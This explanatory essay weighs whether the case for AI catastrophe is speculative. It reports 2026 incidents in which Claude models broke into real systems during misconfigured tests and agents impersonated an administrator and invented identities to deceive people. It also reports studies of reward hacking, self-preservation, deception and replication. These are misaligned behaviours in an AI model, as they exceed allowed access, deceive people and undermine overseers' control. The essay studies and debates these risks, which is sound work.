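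Vermeer, writing in Scientific American, says that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent. Vermeer's team at RAND was sceptical that such predictions help governments make policy or reduce the risk. The range runs from impossible to one in ten, so a minister who read it would not know what to do differently. Forecasters also cannot build a track record of predicting extinction, because nobody would be alive to check the forecast if extinction happened.

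The figures are still useful for some decisions. If a safety measure is cheap enough to be worthwhile at a 1 per cent risk, ministers can adopt it without settling whether the risk is 1 or 10 per cent. For more expensive measures, they would learn more from forecasts of particular steps, such as whether an AI will be able to run a chip factory without human workers by 2035. People could check those forecasts in time to act on them.

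## How much of the case is speculation?

People who call the case for an AI catastrophe speculative may mean that nothing like such a catastrophe has happened, that nobody can test the case, or that the case rests on too many assumptions. These complaints apply to different parts of the argument.

The lack of a precedent counts most against claims 4 and 5, that an AI system has a route to great harm and that people fail to stop it. No AI has killed large numbers of people or kept power that people were trying to take back. The lack of a precedent counts less against claim 3, because AI systems have already done things that the people running them did not want. The complaint about testing most weakens the general claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win. It hardly affects RAND's estimate of how much greenhouse gas would make the Earth uninhabitable, which other scientists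 can check. The number of assumptions matters most for the claim that AI could cause extinction, because almost everything in the argument has to be true. The claim that a company could lose control of one of its models requires far fewer assumptions.

### What has already happened

Until 2026, most evidence of AI systems acting against people came from artificial tests. The attack on Hugging Face was one of several real incidents that year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four others, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside company. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet.

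Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The 481 million figure is a poor guide to how often a connected model would do this, because only 9.2 million of those transcripts had enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, which Claude also carried out.

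These incidents are hard to interpret. Claude had some reason to think its targets were simulated, and someone who robs a bank in a video game hasn't shown any willingness to rob a real one. According to a critic's list of complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back.

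The technology writer Glyn Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue", because the word treats software as a person and hides other important issues. But Moody also describes some worrying behaviour in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026). OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on their tasks. They impersonated an administrator by registering a nearly identical name with one Cyrillic letter. In a British government test, agents invented human identities and used them to deceive people.

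Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien describe that summer much more dramatically, with swarms of agents choosing leaders and investigating "their own mortality". Moody is right that such language can mislead. But the agents did escape their restrictions, share information and pretend to be someone else. That is real evidence for a mild version of claim 3. The companies were also slow to notice, which is some evidence for claim 5. None of this shows that an AI could defeat a serious attempt to stop it.

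### Grading the experiments

In an October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues graded the experimental evidence for loss of control. They read published accounts of how people might lose control of a power-seeking AI and identified eight properties that would contribute to the loss of control. They then chose 19 studies that tested current AI systems for these properties.

They assessed each study for three kinds of validity. *Construct validity* is whether a test measures the property it is supposed to measure, *content validity* is whether it covers the whole property, and *external validity* is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. Three of the authors separately marked each study "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on each kind, and settled differences by majority vote.

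A single "insufficient" mark made a finding "speculative". If most of the marks were "caution", the finding became "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on its direction. If most were "reasonable", it became "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

One of the studies concerned *reward hacking*, in which an AI exploits flaws in how its developers reward it. Researchers trained models on a series of tasks that offered more and more opportunities to cheat. Some of the models then rewrote the code that determined their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. They did this less than 1 per cent of the time, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour. The study got "caution" on all three questions, partly because ordinary training might never include such a series of tasks, which made the finding "weakly plausible".

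Some studies tested more than one property, so there were 25 findings in all. Uuk and colleagues also worked out what stricter and more generous graders might have concluded.

| Property | Findings for and against | Verdict | Strict grader | Generous grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
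| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits only the training) | 1 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
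| Self-preservation | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not probabilities. Even a property that every AI system had would be only "weakly plausible" if all the experiments on it were mediocre. Autonomous replication is "speculative" because two fairly good studies disagree. Uuk and colleagues don't combine the eight verdicts into an estimate for loss of control, because nobody knows how the properties interact or whether a system with all of them would escape control.

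No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity. Many of the experiments also encouraged the behaviour they were looking for, so the models may have been playing a role. Uuk and colleagues cite a comparison with 1970s research on whether apes could learn language. Some of those researchers thought the apes were signing sentences when they were largely imitating their teachers, and people who study scheming AIs could make a similar mistake.

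The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so its verdicts are already old. Its verdict on agency probably understates what current systems can do, because AI agents can now complete much longer tasks. The verdict on situational awareness was uncertain even at the time, because it is the only one that reverses between the strict and generous graders. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

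Three of the six authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and organised a well-known letter in 2023 calling for a pause in its development. Because the same three did all the grading, there is good reason for someone else to repeat it, though the results are less alarming than a campaigner might have wanted. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, but they still found the evidence weak.

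### Tests that nobody should run

Uuk and colleagues think it may be impossible to get realistic evidence about an AI's most dangerous properties without taking unacceptable risks. To show beyond doubt that an AI could copy itself and survive, for example, researchers would have to release it on the internet and then try to get rid of it, which they might be unable to do if the experiment succeeded.

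If responsible tests would seldom reveal a dangerous ability, finding no evidence of one is only slightly reassuring and doesn't prove that an AI is safe. But the lack of evidence should never make anyone more worried, since it isn't evidence of danger.

Researchers can also test parts of a dangerous ability separately. They can find out whether a model can rent a server, copy files or get past an identity check without letting it do all of these in the real world. That leaves some uncertainty about whether it could combine the parts while people were trying to stop it. Accidents can provide some of the missing evidence, as they did in 2026, if companies report them. But Uuk and colleagues point out that people might not detect the most serious kind of accident, or be able to recover from it.

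### Low risk, for the time being

Someone can accept that a superintelligence could be dangerous and still think that today's models are not. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

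The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

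This is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 were not about to destroy humanity, but it is much less reassuring about later models. If a system is safe mainly because it can't do much, it needs a new assessment after every large gain in ability. In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it much more information. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

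Many people who worry about future AI systems think well of current ones. Hubinger, for example, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose the considered values of one Claude model over those of an average human.

There is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra calls the science of loss of control "nascent". When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training has given it better aims or taught it to pass the test.

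### Counting the assumptions

MIRI's researchers argue in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) that AI abilities will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be wrong, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. They conclude from this that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

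Because the conclusion assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence, three claims remain. For extinction to be more likely than not, their probabilities must average about 79 per cent, each conditional on the claims before it. For extinction to be 99 per cent likely, they must average about 99.7 per cent. A reasonable person could hold the first figure after reading the arguments. The second requires near certainty about the aims and abilities of a machine that nobody has built, so the charge of speculation is most convincing here.

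People who think AI is safe also rely on a chain of assumptions. Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment is low has eight main claims, including that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract guests' arguments about AI risk from a popular technology podcast. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The difference is real but too small for the number of premises to make one side's argument speculative and the other's sensible.

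### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more substantial reason for doubt. They expect AI to be important, perhaps as important as electricity or the internet, but reject treating it as a separate species. They argue that AI changes the world only as fast as people and organisations can put it to use. They think this takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because companies have to redesign their work and regulators demand evidence.

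This delay matters for claims 4 and 5. Before a company let an AI run anything important, the AI would have to do well at less important work. A system that took its instructions disastrously literally would probably fail at that work, and the company wouldn't give it more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, to be dealt with like other faults during development and use.

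Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if its true probability may be zero and further research could show that it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers estimated that an asteroid had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and better measurements soon showed that it would miss. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement could show that there is no chance of one. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and want governments to make reducing the uncertainty a priority.

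Thorstad asks why designers would produce an agent willing to ruin everyone else for power, and his challenge also supports this view. Together the two arguments make the best case for doubt, because neither depends on AI remaining weak. Someone could accept every recent advance in mathematics and programming and still think that AI will gain power over the world slowly and with many checks. The incidents of 2026 are a problem for this argument, though, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test rather than earning access to important systems by proving themselves reliable. The normal-technology view describes how careful organisations adopt new tools, but an AI could also gain access by accident or by breaking in, and AI companies use their newest models themselves before anyone else does. In the view's favour, people found and stopped the agents, and the damage was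 limited.

### Is it safe to wait for better evidence?

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Nobody can calculate the risk from past cases, as an insurer does for car accidents, or from an established theory. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which is a poor basis for imposing burdens on people who judge differently.

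In *Science and speculation* (2026), Cotra strongly disagrees with them about the danger but has more sympathy for this argument than most people who are equally worried. Cotra compares science to a court, which excludes some informative evidence so that people with different starting beliefs can accept the result. This makes science slow to reach the truth. In 1896, for example, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the Earth by, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus formed.

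With a fast-moving danger, a delay like that could be fatal. But other forecasters have been confident and wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Arrhenius also had measurements of how gases absorb heat, while AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what aims a given kind of training will produce. When researchers trained models on a narrow task and found that they misbehaved much more widely, the result was a surprise, and the researchers wrote that a mature science of alignment would have predicted it.

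Whether to wait depends largely on whether a clear warning would come in time. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 1,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of happening. People who wait will pay for the measure only if they see a warning, but they will suffer the catastrophe if it comes without one. If there is a 90 per cent chance that a warning would come first, waiting has an expected cost of about 5, compared with 1 for acting now. Waiting is cheaper only if that chance is above about 98 per cent.

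The sceptics can reply that nobody can justify the 5 per cent figure. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000, the expected loss is only 0.1, and waiting is the better choice even if no warning ever comes. Uuk and colleagues accept that societies can't prepare for every imaginable danger. They think the weak evidence they found justifies more research and monitoring, but not alarm.

Precautions can also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures designed for a superintelligence would make things worse, for example by concentrating control of AI in a few hands. They prefer to make society more resilient. The argument for acting early is therefore strongest for measures that are cheap or useful anyway, such as reporting incidents and letting outsiders test models. Justifying a worldwide halt to development would take better evidence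 or a much higher estimate of the risk.

### Where the two sides part

Koçak and colleagues found that the podcast's optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about current facts or values. The models compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk and classified the conclusions as incompatible in 82 per cent of them. People debating AI companions disagree much more about what counts as real human connection and what is worth having.

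One pair was Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. Both think human extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation attempts as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly, so that nobody keeps a decisive lead, and defences to keep pace with attacks. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like writing the most complex program in history and keeping it free of errors for a century or more.

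Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and people don't always give their real reasons in public, but another survey of expert opinion found similar divisions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts by what they expect. Some think whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world, some think humanity will lose control of it, and others think AI will replace much human labour without overturning civilisation. The first two groups largely agree about the pace of progress but disagree about whether the builders could control what they built. The third group doesn't think AI will become powerful enough for domination or loss of control. Andrea Miotti, a co-author, runs an organisation that campaigns against superintelligence, but the categories don't depend on which view is right.

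Cotra has suggested a more specific question in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026). Many people who aren't very worried do now expect human-level AI within a few years, but think it will take much longer to transform the physical world. Suppose that in 2028 an AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and other physical technologies. How many years' worth of progress at the old rate would these fields then make in one year?

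If the answer is two, a decade's worth of progress would take five years, and people would have time to notice problems and respond. If it is a hundred, it would take about five weeks. A sceptic who came to believe the answer was a hundred would have much more reason to worry about claims 4 and 5, and a pessimist who came to believe it was two would have less. People could begin to find out well before anyone built a superintelligence, by measuring how much AI speeds up work in real laboratories and factories. Sceptics and pessimists might still disagree after seeing the results. Koçak and colleagues describe an earlier project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk discussed their differences for months and hardly changed their minds.
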